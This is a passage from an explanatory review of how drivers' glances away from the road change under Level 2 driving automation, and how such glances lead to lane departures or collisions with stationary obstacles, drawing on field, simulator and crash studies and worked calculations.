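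According to Ebel and colleagues, Noble and colleagues (2021) had already reported a similar pattern in 19 drivers. With ACC and lane centering on, drivers made longer and more frequent glances away from the road, but mean glance duration and secondary tasks did not differ reliably. Noble's and Anderson's teams drew their samples from the same Virginia Tech recording project, so the two studies are not fully independent.

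In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) found that at least some drivers did more secondary tasks when using Level 2 automation than when driving manually. They lent each of 29 people in the Boston area one of two 2017 Volvo S90s for four weeks, and used video to code how often drivers handled a phone, operated the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or reached for objects. They did not measure gaze. The nine heaviest users of Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, spent about a third of their time with it on such tasks, roughly twice the share in their manual driving.

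The studies also define secondary tasks differently. Anderson and colleagues included conversations with passengers, which don't require drivers to look away from the road, but not eating or grooming. Reagan and colleagues included eating and grooming but analysed only tasks that require drivers to use their eyes and hands. The evidence that drivers do more secondary tasks under Level 2 automation is therefore weaker than the evidence that they look away for longer.

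### How behaviour changes over weeks

Reagan and colleagues divided their 29 drivers into three groups because Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project. The table shows the share of motorway driving time spent on visual-manual tasks and the hours driven with Pilot Assist.

| | Group A (10 people) | Group B (10 people) | Group C (9 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
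| Manual, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Pilot Assist hours, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Pilot Assist hours, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Groups A and B at first did fewer tasks with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but later did more than three times as many with it as they had at the start. This increase is weak evidence of growing trust because it is based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group B spent 24.7 per cent of its Pilot Assist time on tasks, but it used the system for only 0.6 hours, so this amounts to about nine minutes for the whole group. A few long episodes of eating could account for much of that. Group B's increase came from eating, grooming and similar activities, while its use of phones and car controls fell from 6.7 to 1.3 per cent of the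 time. In group A, phone manipulation rose from 1.3 to 6.3 per cent.

The best-known result from this project concerns the ten drivers in group A. According to a corrected news release from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were over three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to drive with both hands off the wheel. In the 2024 re-analysis, however, 17 is the odds ratio between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks. Compared with the first two weeks, the odds of taking both hands off were about 10 times as high, and the share of time with both hands off rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent.

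Group C was already doing many secondary tasks in the first two weeks. These drivers spent far more time on motorways. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the journal version of the study, suggests that frequent driving where the system performs well may speed up the change. Group C also differed in its training, which emphasised the benefits of the automation, and in its updated software, which kept lane centering active in more places. The study cannot separate the effects of motorway driving, training and software.

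*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) followed thirty Salt Lake City-area commuters, all new to Level 2 automation, as they each drove a Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac for six to eight weeks. Drivers used their smartphones more as the weeks passed, but the increase was similar with and without automation, so they may have been getting used to the car or the cameras rather than to the automation. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, which may explain why it appeared to rise later.

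The cars' warnings about hands or eyes became more frequent over the weeks, which suggests that drivers supervised the automation less strictly. This partly supports a theory from Dunn and colleagues' 2019 report for the AAA Foundation, a US road-safety organisation. They proposed that drivers are cautious while they learn a system and become more willing to divert their attention once it is familiar.

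The effect of practice may depend on the road. Reagan and colleagues cite measurements from the same Salt Lake City project showing that drivers' workload with automation was lower after six weeks, but only on the simpler of the motorways tested.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), a study of 16 Tesla owners, reports that glances down and to the centre screen increased as soon as drivers turned Autopilot on, as did hands-free driving. Owners may have learned over weeks what the system allows, and so change their behaviour whenever they switch it on. Some drivers may also turn Autopilot on because they already want to look at a phone.

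### Easy roads as a rival explanation

Most of these studies compare times when drivers chose to use automation with times when they did not. If drivers prefer automation on quiet, simple roads, where they would text more anyway, automation can appear to cause texting even when it doesn't.

Suppose drivers text for 10 per cent of the time on easy stretches and 4 per cent on difficult ones, whether or not automation is on, and that easy stretches make up 90 per cent of their automated driving but only 30 per cent of the driving they choose to do manually. They then text for 9.4 per cent of the time with automation and 5.8 per cent without it. Automation appears to increase texting by more than half, but the difference comes entirely from where drivers use it.

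Cooper and colleagues designed their study to detect this problem. They told participants not to use automation on one randomly chosen day a week, and compared that day with another day of similar weather when participants could choose whether to use it. Video coders covered the automation icons with painter's tape so they didn't know which mode they were watching when they recorded drivers' behaviour. They coded 297 hours of motorway commuting, 124 of them with automation on.

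Drivers used automation less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving more demanding. They texted more and did more secondary tasks overall while using automation than when they chose to steer. Neither difference was statistically reliable when automation was compared with days when drivers had to steer, and the only clear increase was in listening to the radio.

For most measures, including texting, the average on days without automation fell between the averages for automated and manual driving on other days. The same would be true of the hypothetical drivers. If automation normally covers 70 per cent of their driving, they would text 8.3 per cent of the time on a day of manual driving, compared with 9.4 per cent in automated driving and 5.8 per cent in manual driving on other days.

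This is the strongest evidence that other studies overstate how much automation increases secondary tasks, but automation may still have an effect. Texting was somewhat more common with automation than on the no-automation days, and 30 drivers may be too few to establish a small difference. Participants may also have carried habits from automated days into no-automation days, which would narrow the gap.

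Cooper and colleagues did not measure glances, so their data would not show a change if drivers sent the same number of messages but looked at the phone for longer each time. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Anderson and colleagues, who found that drivers spent more time looking away from the road but found no clear increase in tasks.

Easy roads could also explain some of the longer glances, but probably not all. Ebel and colleagues found longer glances under Level 2 automation at similar speeds, on both straight roads and bends. But they did not account for traffic, which also affects how long drivers are willing to look away.

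### Functional vigilance and difficult moments

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Lex Fridman's group at MIT studied whether drivers using Autopilot respond in time when something goes wrong. They examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and identified more than 8,000 "tricky situations". According to Rei's Slashdot post *MIT Study*, drivers anticipated the difficulty in 90.6 per cent of these and reacted promptly in another 4.5 per cent. The remaining 4.9 per cent were classed as "other", and the group recorded no slow or missed responses. The researchers concluded that drivers in this dataset maintained "functional vigilance", meaning they stayed attentive enough to supervise the system.

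The Drive, in *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, argued that the MIT study falls well short of showing that safety concerns about Autopilot are unfounded. The way the researchers selected situations is a serious limitation. They started from moments when Autopilot was switched off, which usually means the driver had acted. A driver who looked at a phone while the car came close to a hazard and never intervened would not be in the sample. The cars also covered only about 181,000 km on Autopilot, too little to show how drivers respond to very rare failures.

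The MIT result is still consistent with the glance studies. Drivers who look away more on average may adapt sensibly by looking up where they are likely to be needed.

In field data, Morando, Victor and Dozza found that drivers looked at the road more when another vehicle was within 50 metres ahead, but the increase was smaller with ACC and the lane keeping aid than in manual driving.

Anderson and colleagues found a similar difference at junctions. In manual driving, people glanced away less often in clips where they drove straight through a junction than on open stretches. With Autopilot, they glanced away less often only when turning. In clips that ended with driving straight through a junction, drivers looked away for 3.7 seconds longer with Autopilot than without it. Some of this extra time probably came before the junction, since the researchers classified each 30-second clip by its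 last 6 seconds. Still, drivers must watch for cars crossing from the side, even if the automation is steering well.

### Instructions, cameras and different systems

Researchers' instructions also affect the results. Gaspar and Carney told participants to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with, and Cooper and colleagues gave similar advice. Cooper's participants used automation for more than 70 per cent of their motorway driving. Reagan and colleagues left the choice to drivers, who steered and controlled speed themselves more than 60 per cent of the time. Encouraging people to use automation produces more data, but some of it comes from people who might otherwise have left the automation off, and who may supervise it more carefully than enthusiasts do.

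Most participants also knew that cameras were filming them. This probably made them text less, so the recorded levels may be too low. Because the cameras ran during both manual and automated driving, they should not by themselves remove a difference between the two. They could shrink it if people are especially careful about the behaviour they think researchers are looking for. The Mercedes data came from the cars' built-in sensors, which stored no video.

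Anderson and colleagues suggest that their Tesla owners may have looked away more because the cars monitored steering torque but not gaze. The Cars.com article mentions two earlier studies of other makes with ACC and lane centering, in which 8 to 11 per cent of glances down or to the centre controls exceeded 2 seconds, compared with 22 per cent under Autopilot. Different roads, drivers and methods could account for some of that gap. Cooper's study included a Cadillac whose system monitors gaze, but only one participant drove it.

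There is less field evidence on hands-free driving. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, studied how 14 drivers' gaze and control of the car changed when a hands-free system handed back control. How drivers respond to a takeover is different from how often they look at a phone during uneventful driving.

Some of the evidence on Tesla's Full Self-Driving, whose supervised version can also handle junctions, comes from interviews. Nordhoff and colleagues (2023), cited by Reagan and colleagues, interviewed owners who used Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, and some described defeating the sensors to avoid reminders to steer. Interviews can reveal deliberate misuse but cannot measure how common it is or how long drivers look away.

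Results from older cars may not carry over to these newer systems. Most of the recordings described here were made between 2014 and 2022. Drivers have less reason to look up when a system requires intervention less often, but a camera that monitors gaze may cut short their longest glances away from the road. Measuring the combined effect would require glance recordings from the newer cars, ideally with assigned days of manual driving, as in Cooper's study.

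## How a glance away leads to a lane departure

A moving car never points exactly along its lane. When people steer by hand, small errors build up while they look away, and drivers correct the errors once they look back. Lane centering normally makes these corrections for the driver, but if it stops during a five-second glance at a phone, the car may leave its lane before the driver looks up.

### Looking away while steering by hand

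In the early 1960s, John Senders drove on a highway wearing a motorcycle helmet with a sandblasted visor, which let in light but hid all detail. In Improbable Research's *Interview with Distracted-Driving Pioneer Senders* (2011), he describes a timer that raised the visor for a quarter of a second, half a second or longer before it dropped. Researchers call this method visual occlusion.

In *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving* (1967), Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues intermittently occluded drivers' view of the road. They either fixed how often drivers could see the road and measured how fast they were willing to drive, or fixed the speed and let drivers decide when to look. At higher speeds, drivers tolerated shorter periods without vision.

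Godthelp, Milgram and Blaauw (1984) proposed that drivers judge how soon the car would leave the lane. They developed a measure of this, time to line crossing, and tested it on a straight road where drivers chose how long to go without seeing. The chosen periods corresponded closely to the time to line crossing. Drivers who are steering therefore seem to adjust their glances to how much time they have, rather than looking up after a fixed number of seconds.

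This judgement depends on knowing how the car handles. According to *Effects of vehicle handling characteristics on driving strategy*, drivers kept matching their blind periods to the time to line crossing in a car that understeered heavily, turning less than the driver might expect. They adapted much less accurately to a car that oversteered, in which steering errors grow faster.

A simple model shows what goes wrong during the glance. Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Lane Keeping Behavior of Visually Distracted Drivers Using Inverse Suboptimal Control*, describe the car's movement with equations that reduce to:

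rate of change of y = v × φ

rate of change of φ = v × (k − κ)

Here y is the car's sideways position in the lane, v is its speed, and φ is the angle in radians between the car and the lane. k is the curvature of the car's path, and κ is the curvature of the lane. Schmitt and colleagues assume that drivers who look away can still feel the angle of the steering wheel but no longer see y or φ, so they can hold the wheel still but cannot tell whether the car is drifting.

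The car's position therefore becomes more variable even if the driver holds the wheel steady. Suppose a car is in the middle of a straight lane, with 0.88 metres to spare on each side, each time the driver looks away, and its heading error varies from glance to glance with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. At 30 metres per second, the standard deviation of its sideways position is 0.21 metres after 2 seconds and 0.52 metres after 5 seconds. If the errors are normally distributed, the car almost never reaches a lane line within 2 seconds, but it reaches one in about 9 per cent of 5-second glances.

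Schmitt and colleagues tested their model with seven drivers on a public highway. The drivers steered by hand while ACC held the speed at 80 to 110 km/h, so they could not slow down to make up for looking away. As a secondary task, they read a series of ones and twos from a display and typed them on a number pad. The model predicted steering and glances with less error than a combination of two established models, including at speeds that were not in the data used to fit it. Seven drivers are too few to show how much lane keeping varies between people, but the result supports the idea that the risk of a glance depends on speed and road shape as well as how long the glance lasts.

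### How lane centering loses the lane

While lane centering works, the time to line crossing is practically unlimited. When the system fails, that time immediately drops to a few seconds, and drivers have had no chance to learn from experience how short it is.

Several features of the road can cause a failure:

- **Faded or missing markings.** The camera may find only one lane line, or none.
- **Work zones.** Old lines may remain visible next to temporary ones, and the system may follow the wrong pair.
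- **Splits and exits.** The lines on either side of the car move apart, and the system may follow a line that leads out of the lane, as a Tesla did before the fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California.
- **Sharp bends.** Carmakers limit how strongly lane centering can steer, so it may turn too little for the bend at the current speed.

The system may switch off, or it may stay on and steer along the wrong path. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, point out that a system tracking poor or outdated markings may not detect its error, and so gives no alert. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks.) When the system does switch off, the only sign may be a changed symbol on the dashboard. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, observe that for someone looking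 at a phone, this is effectively a silent failure too, meaning one without an alert.

### How much time the driver has

A typical US motorway lane is 3.66 metres wide. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of it has a margin, m, on each side of:

m = (3.66 − 1.9) / 2 = 0.88 metres

Suppose lane centering stops working on a straight road while the car points half a degree (0.0087 radians) away from the lane's direction. At 30 metres per second, it moves sideways at 30 × 0.0087 = 0.26 metres per second, so:

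time to line crossing = m / (v × φ) = 0.88 / 0.26 ≈ 3.4 seconds

If the car is already off-centre, with only 0.6 metres to spare, the time falls to 2.3 seconds.

A bend leaves less time. If the car stops turning and goes straight on, the lane curves away from it. The angle between car and lane starts at zero and grows to v × t / R after t seconds, where R is the radius of the bend. Adding up the sideways movement gives:

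y = (v × t)² / (2 × R)

The car reaches the line when y equals the margin m, so:

time to line crossing = √(2 × R × m) / v

With a radius of 1,000 metres, this is √1,760 / 30, or about 1.4 seconds. Drivers would hardly consider such a bend sharp. The table compares this case with others, all at 30 metres per second and starting from the middle of the lane.

| Situation | Time to line crossing | Sideways speed at the line |
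|---|---|---|
| Straight road, heading error of 0.5 degrees | 3.4 s | 0.26 m/s |
| Car stops turning, bend of 2,000 m radius | 2.0 s | 0.9 m/s |
| Car stops turning, bend of 1,000 m radius | 1.4 s | 1.3 m/s |
| Car stops turning, bend of 500 m radius | 1.0 s | 1.8 m/s |

The last column matters because turning the wheel does not stop the sideways movement at once. To keep the wheels inside the line on the 1,000-metre bend, a driver must begin correcting within about 1.2 seconds of the failure, even if the driver can instantly accelerate the car back towards the lane at 2 metres per second squared. On the straight road, the same driver can wait almost the full 3.4 seconds.

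The common shortcut of dividing the remaining distance to the line by the car's current sideways speed is misleading in bends. Halfway through the 1.4 seconds, it gives an estimate of 1.0 second when only 0.7 seconds remain. *A comparison of different ways to approximate time-to-line crossing (TLC)* reports that this shortcut performed poorly even in normal driving, while a method that accounted for the car's curved path performed well.

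These times are similar to, or shorter than, many of the glances that cameras record under Level 2 automation. The risk depends on how much of the glance is left when the system fails. If the failure comes at a random moment during a 2-second glance, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least 1.4 seconds remain. For a 5-second glance, the chance is 72 per cent. Longer glances are also more likely to coincide with a failure.

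### Silent failures in driving simulators

Most of the evidence on silent steering failures comes from simulator experiments. Louw's team, Mole's team and Shen have all run such experiments. Shen reported one in *Quantifying Drivers' Responses to Failures of Semi-autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2016) and later published it with David Neyens.

| | Louw and colleagues | Mole and colleagues | Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
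| Drivers analysed | 30 | 19 | 48, half of them under Level 2 |
| Simulator | Moving | Fixed | Fixed |
| Speed | 31 m/s | 8 m/s | 29 m/s |
| Road | Motorway, straight or 1,000 m bends | Bends of 80 m radius | Straight motorway |
| Failure | System switches off, with a slight steering offset | Constant steering error, from slight to severe | System fails as a side wind pushes the car |
| Secondary task | Finding arrows on a touchscreen | Counting spoken letters | Watching film clips |
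| Drivers expected failures | Yes | Yes | No |

In Louw's experiment, drivers kept their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. On one drive, they only had to read words aloud from signs above or beside the road. On the other, they also repeatedly searched a grid of 16 arrows for one that pointed upwards and tried to beat a target score. Each drive lasted about 12 minutes and included six failures.

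Drivers took over after 2.18 seconds on average with the arrows task and after 1.49 seconds without it. (Louw and colleagues swap these two averages in one sentence of their article, but they state clearly that the arrows task slowed drivers down.) Drivers also left the lane more often with the task. The researchers counted a lane excursion only when the centre of the car entered the next lane, which happened in 35 failures with the arrows task and 15 without it, or roughly 20 and 8 per cent.

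The eye-tracking data help to explain the delay. In the 10 seconds before a failure, drivers doing the arrows task directed half of their fixations at the task and 34 per cent at the road ahead. Drivers without the task directed about 75 per cent at the road. But in the 2 seconds after the failure, the share of these drivers' fixations on the dashboard display and steering wheel rose from 19 to 33 per cent. They were probably checking whether the automation was still on, at a moment when the car needed steering.

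Drivers took over sooner in bends (1.52 seconds) than on straights (2.41 seconds), yet 32 of the 50 lane excursions began in bends. A failure is easier to notice in a bend, but the calculation above suggests that most excursions began there because the car can gain sideways speed quickly and the driver has to turn the wheel further to bring it back.

Reaction time alone can therefore be misleading. In Shen's results, drivers under Level 2 automation first moved the wheel 1.27 seconds after the wind struck, compared with 0.69 seconds for those steering by hand. The wind took about 1.48 seconds to push the car over the line, so the average Level 2 driver reacted before the car left the lane. But the Level 2 drivers then spent 4.65 seconds outside the lane, compared with 2.07 seconds for the manual drivers. They also turned the wheel further, by up to 18 degrees on average, compared with 11.

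Part of the difference may come from speed. All the manual drivers slowed down as they steered back, while none of the Level 2 drivers switched off ACC, so their cars stayed at 65 mph (105 km/h). The manual drivers were also already steering when the wind struck, so the comparison is a test of Level 2 driving as a whole, not just of glances away.

In Shen's study, drivers' average glance at the film lasted 1.25 seconds in manual driving and 5.12 seconds under Level 2. Glance length also varied far more among the Level 2 drivers, with a standard deviation of 5.80 seconds, compared with 0.79 seconds for the manual drivers.

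Watching the film slowed reactions from 0.84 to 1.13 seconds across both groups, but it did not reliably lengthen the time Level 2 drivers spent outside the lane. However, the published averages understate the film's effect because Shen excluded two people who failed to respond at all while watching it under Level 2 automation.

Mole and colleagues studied how drivers respond when they keep looking ahead. Participants supervised 15-second stretches of automated driving and pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. The researchers varied how quickly the car would leave the road if nobody acted. Without the letter-counting task, the average result was:

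time left at takeover ≈ 0.33 + 0.36 × time available at the failure

A driver with 3.4 seconds available would thus take over after about 1.8 seconds, with 1.6 seconds left. When failures were gentler, people reacted later but kept a larger margin. Counting letters, a mental task that left the eyes free, reduced the margin by about 0.1 seconds, but this is weak evidence about the effect of looking at a phone.

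The cars left the road in only 0.25 per cent of the trials. But Mole and colleagues also used their data to predict what would happen if a car stopped turning on a real bend, such as a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 metres at 70 mph (113 km/h). They calculated that one extra second of delay would lead to a lane departure in more than 75 per cent of failures. A driver looking at a phone could easily take an extra second to look up.

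In the same study, about 61 per cent of the variation in the time left at takeover was between responses by the same person, and about 35 per cent was between different people. A driver who has caught several failures in time may therefore still be too slow for the next one.

### What the simulators leave out

Motion is the most obvious omission in a fixed simulator. On a bend with a 1,000-metre radius, a driver travelling at 30 metres per second feels a sideways acceleration of 0.9 metres per second squared, if the road isn't banked. This sensation disappears when the car stops turning, and a driver looking at a phone might notice the change. A steady drift on a straight road produces no sideways acceleration, so the driver feels little. Fixed simulators may therefore exaggerate how late drivers respond in bends, but probably not how late they respond to a slow drift. Mole and colleagues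 acknowledge that the lack of motion and vehicle sounds may have slowed their participants' responses.

Other features of these experiments probably made drivers react faster than they would on the road. In Louw's study, takeover time fell from 2.21 seconds at the first failure to 1.57 seconds at the third, as drivers came to expect failures every few minutes. In ordinary driving, months may pass between failures. Mole's participants faced no traffic and completed nearly 200 trials each. Shen's drivers had no warning that the system would fail, but they were all aged 18 to 25 and drove for only half an hour.

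Drivers may be more careful on a real motorway because the danger is real, but it is hard to say how far this offsets the effect of expecting a failure in a simulator. The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute times, and they consistently show that a visual secondary task delays the driver's first response. The evidence that such a task leads to more lane departures comes mainly from Louw's experiment.

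### Whether lane departure warnings close the gap

A lane departure warning alerts the driver when the car is about to cross a line. Shen tested one by repeating the wind experiment with another 48 people. They heard a series of beeps as soon as the car began to drift, about 1.48 seconds before it would cross the line.

Under Level 2 automation, drivers who were watching the film reacted 0.30 seconds sooner with the warning than without it. When they were not watching, they reacted only 0.08 seconds sooner. The warning also reduced the largest steering movement from 18 to 14 degrees, still more than the 11 degrees for manual drivers. It did not reliably shorten the time spent outside the lane. The groups with and without the warning took part in separate experiments, so other differences between them could have affected the results, although they were similar in age and attitudes to automation.

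An alarm was also not enough in an earlier experiment by Shen, in which 36 drivers heard two beeps each time the lane centering failed. The 18 who were also using ACC still reacted more slowly and strayed further from the middle of the lane than the 18 who controlled their own speed. Fifteen of the ACC users had not been holding the wheel. Of the drivers without ACC, 17 lifted a foot from the accelerator before they took hold of the wheel, which slowed the car and gave them more time.

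Shen's warning in the wind experiment came at the earliest possible moment. A system that waits until the car is close to the line gives much less help in a bend. If the warning sounds when the wheels are 0.3 metres from the line, the driver in the worked example of a half-degree drift has 1.1 seconds before crossing it, which may be just enough. On the 1,000-metre bend, the driver has only 0.26 seconds, less than Shen's drivers needed to react even when they were steering by hand.

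Warning sounds that indicate which way to steer could save some time. In *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025) blanked the screens of a fixed simulator for at least 4 seconds during hands-on Level 2 driving, then had 48 drivers steer around a lorry. Drivers began steering sooner when they heard "left" or "right" in the matching ear than when they heard "look". The study did not test lane drift, but a driver who looks up mid-bend also has to work out which way to steer.

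Warnings may also increase drivers' trust in the system. Afterwards, Shen's Level 2 drivers who had heard the beeps rated their trust in the lane centering at 9.8 out of 15, compared with 8.1 for those who had not, even though the system had failed twice for both groups. If greater trust leads to longer glances, which Shen did not test, it could cancel part of the warnings' benefit.

Lane departure warnings usually rely on the same kind of camera and the same painted lines as lane centering, so if faded markings cause the steering to fail, the warning may fail too. If the system follows an old line through a work zone, the car can appear centered to the system, and no warning will sound as the car leaves the actual lane.

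## How a glance away leads to a collision with an obstacle

A car can stay centered in its lane and still hit a stopped lorry if neither ACC nor the driver responds to it. The driver needs more time than in most lane departures, because stopping from motorway speed takes several seconds, while a small turn of the wheel can correct a drift.

### How drivers notice that a gap is closing

As a car approaches a vehicle ahead, the image of that vehicle on the driver's retina expands, which researchers call looming. A vehicle of width w at distance d covers an angle θ of about w / d radians. If the gap is closing at speed c, the angle grows at a rate of w × c / d². Dividing the growth rate by the angle gives a quantity called inverse tau:

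inverse tau = (growth rate of θ) / θ = c / d = 1 / time to collision

The width cancels out, so in principle a driver can judge the time to collision from the image alone, without knowing the other vehicle's size, distance or speed.

However, the cue is faint at long range. The table shows what a driver travelling at 33.4 metres per second (75 mph, or 120 km/h) sees when approaching a stationary car 1.8 metres wide.

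| Distance | Time to collision | Width of image | Growth of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 7.5 s | 0.41° | 0.06° per second |
| 131 m | 3.9 s | 0.79° | 0.20° per second |
| 50 m | 1.5 s | 2.1° | 1.4° per second |

Ordinary tail lights look much the same on a stopped car as on a moving one. According to the NTSB, drivers on a lit motorway with little traffic can tell that a vehicle ahead is stationary mainly by looming, the growth of its image as they approach. At 250 metres, a car looks slightly narrower than a full moon, and its image grows 25 times more slowly than at 50 metres.

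Researchers long described a driver's response to a hazard as a fixed delay. A much-cited review from 2000 put the brake reaction time at 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a fully expected event, 1.25 seconds for a common one such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, tested this idea on 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes that cameras had recorded in cars, lorries and buses in real traffic. They fitted a line to each driver's deceleration that starts level, rises steadily as braking builds up, then levels off. The first bend marks the start of braking.

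Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after looming reached a certain level, and sooner when the gap was closing faster. They also increased their braking faster in more urgent situations. A driver who seems slow to respond when timed from when the hazard first appeared may therefore have responded fairly quickly to looming that built up later.

The sample contains only events that ended in a crash or a hard evasive manoeuvre, so it leaves out drivers who noticed the problem early and braked gently. Markkula and colleagues also excluded 11 events in which the driver was still looking away at impact or when the time to collision was lowest, so their results describe what drivers do once their eyes are back on the road.

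The brain may add up the looming signal over time and trigger braking when the total reaches a threshold. This would explain why drivers respond faster to stronger looming, but the explanation is less certain than the pattern itself. *A farewell to brake reaction times* compares the idea with the data but does not fit such a model. According to *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of these models, an earlier version by Markkula matched how people brake behind a slowing vehicle, but it braked earlier than real drivers do behind a stationary one. This error is worrying because stationary vehicles are the case that matters most under Level 2 automation.

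Whatever the exact mechanism, a driver looking at a phone sees little or nothing of the obstacle's expanding image. By the time the driver looks up, the image may be expanding fast enough to prompt a quick response, but the car may already be too close to avoid a collision.

### When the glance and the closing coincide

Victor and colleagues (2015) studied rear-end events from SHRP 2, a US naturalistic driving study that recorded 3,147 drivers over more than 80 million kilometres. Their sample of 46 crashes and 211 near-crashes makes up most of Markkula's data. They found that rear-end crashes happen when the driver looks away while the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing rapidly. Even a short glance can lead to a crash if the vehicle ahead brakes hard just after the driver looks down, though a long one may do no harm if the gap is steady.

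Suppose a driver is following 45 metres behind another vehicle, both at 30 metres per second, and looks away just as the vehicle ahead begins to slow. If the driver's own car keeps its speed, the time to collision at the end of the glance is:

| Vehicle ahead | After a 2-second glance | After a 5-second glance |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | Gap not closing | Gap not closing |
| Slows at 1 m/s² | 21.5 s | 6.5 s |
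| Brakes at 6 m/s² | 2.8 s | Collision after 3.9 s |

The driver has more than twice as much time left after the 5-second glance during gentle slowing as after the 2-second glance during hard braking, so glance duration alone poorly predicts whether a particular glance ends in a crash.

Victor's team also found that when distracted drivers looked back and saw the threat, the time they took to react visibly, for example by changing expression or moving a leg towards the brake, depended strongly on how quickly they were closing on it. Markkula's team later extended this result to measurements of braking.

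Most SHRP 2 drivers controlled their own speed, but Level 2 automation changes which situations are dangerous. ACC normally brakes when the vehicle ahead slows, so it handles most of the cases in the table without the driver's help. The remaining danger comes from obstacles that ACC does not respond to. If the obstacle is a stationary vehicle, the closing speed is the car's full speed from the start, and every second of looking away reduces the time to collision by a full second.

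### How far a car travels before it can stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 33.4 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 0.7 g (6.87 metres per second squared), which is hard braking on a dry road:

distance while responding = 33.4 × 1.5 = 50 metres

distance while braking = 33.4² / (2 × 6.87) = 81 metres

total = 131 metres, or 131 / 33.4 ≈ 3.9 seconds of travel at the original speed

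At least 3.9 seconds before the car would hit the vehicle, the driver must therefore recognise that the vehicle is stopped. A driver who sees it but takes it for moving traffic has no reason to brake.

The 1.5-second response time is an assumption, and Markkula's results suggest that no single value is right. The driver needs 115 metres (3.4 seconds) with a 1-second response and 148 metres (4.4 seconds) with a 2-second response.

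Looking away may slow a driver's response even after the driver looks back at the road. The NTSB describes a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which people drove manually and hazards appeared only after they had looked back, with a time to collision of about 2.5 seconds. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and had no collisions. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and collided more often. The distance covered while looking away cannot explain the difference, because the hazards had not yet appeared. Drivers seem to need time to reassess the traffic after looking away, and more time after a longer glance.

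At 33.4 metres per second, a car covers 67 metres during a 2-second glance and 167 metres, more than the whole stopping distance, during a 5-second glance. In the next table, the driver looks away when a stopped vehicle is 250 metres ahead and, after looking back, responds and brakes as in the first calculation.

| Glance | Distance covered while looking away | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
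| 2 s | 67 m | 183 m | Stops 52 m short |
| 3 s | 100 m | 150 m | Stops 18 m short |
| 4 s | 134 m | 116 m | Hits the vehicle at 52 km/h |
| 5 s | 167 m | 83 m | Hits the vehicle at 93 km/h |

The outcome worsens abruptly as the glance gets longer. A glance of up to a little over 3.5 seconds causes no collision, and the driver may not notice how close they came to one. Lengthening the glance from 4 to 5 seconds adds about 40 km/h to the impact speed.

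Steering can still avoid an obstacle when it is too late to brake. Moving a car 2 metres sideways at an average acceleration of 3 metres per second squared takes about 1.2 seconds, so a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond could begin responding when the obstacle is 2.7 seconds away, instead of the 3.9 seconds needed for braking. But the next lane has to be empty, and a driver who has just looked up from a phone is unlikely to know whether it is.

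### Obstacles that come into view late

These calculations assume a clear view of the obstacle, but a vehicle ahead can hide a stopped one until it changes lanes, a situation that test organisations call a cut-out.

Suppose a car is following 2 seconds behind another at 33.4 metres per second, and the leading driver swerves 1.5 seconds before reaching a stopped vehicle. The following driver can first see the obstacle about 3.5 seconds before impact. That is less than the 3.9 seconds needed to stop, so even an attentive driver who only brakes would hit it at about 51 km/h. If the driver looks away for the first of those 3.5 seconds, a glance that would be harmless on most stretches of motorway, the impact speed rises to about 92 km/h.

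The calculation leaves out an advantage that attentive drivers have, which is that they can take a sudden swerve by the vehicle ahead as a warning. A driver looking at a screen misses both the swerve and the obstacle. ACC can make matters worse. If the leading vehicle was travelling below the set speed and the system does not respond to the obstacle revealed by the swerve, it will treat the lane as clear and accelerate.

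Bends and crests also shorten the view, and speed then strongly affects how long a driver can look away and still stop in time. The NTSB calculated that drivers could see a stopped car from at least 160 metres on the bend of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia where one of two fatal BlueCruise crashes happened. A car covers 160 metres in about 5 seconds at 71 mph (114 km/h) and 7.9 seconds at the posted 45 mph (72 km/h). With the same response time and braking as before, a driver at 71 mph needs 3.8 of those seconds to stop and can look away for only 1.2 seconds as the stopped car comes into view, compared with about 5 seconds at 45 mph.

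### Why the car may not brake

ACC that slows reliably for moving traffic may still not stop for a stationary vehicle. On the 2022 Mach-E, this is partly by design. Ford told the NTSB that above 65 mph (105 km/h), the ACC does not slow for stationary vehicles, even those it has detected. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving. The rule therefore applies to a car that broke down ten minutes earlier, but not to one that brakes to a halt while the system is tracking it.

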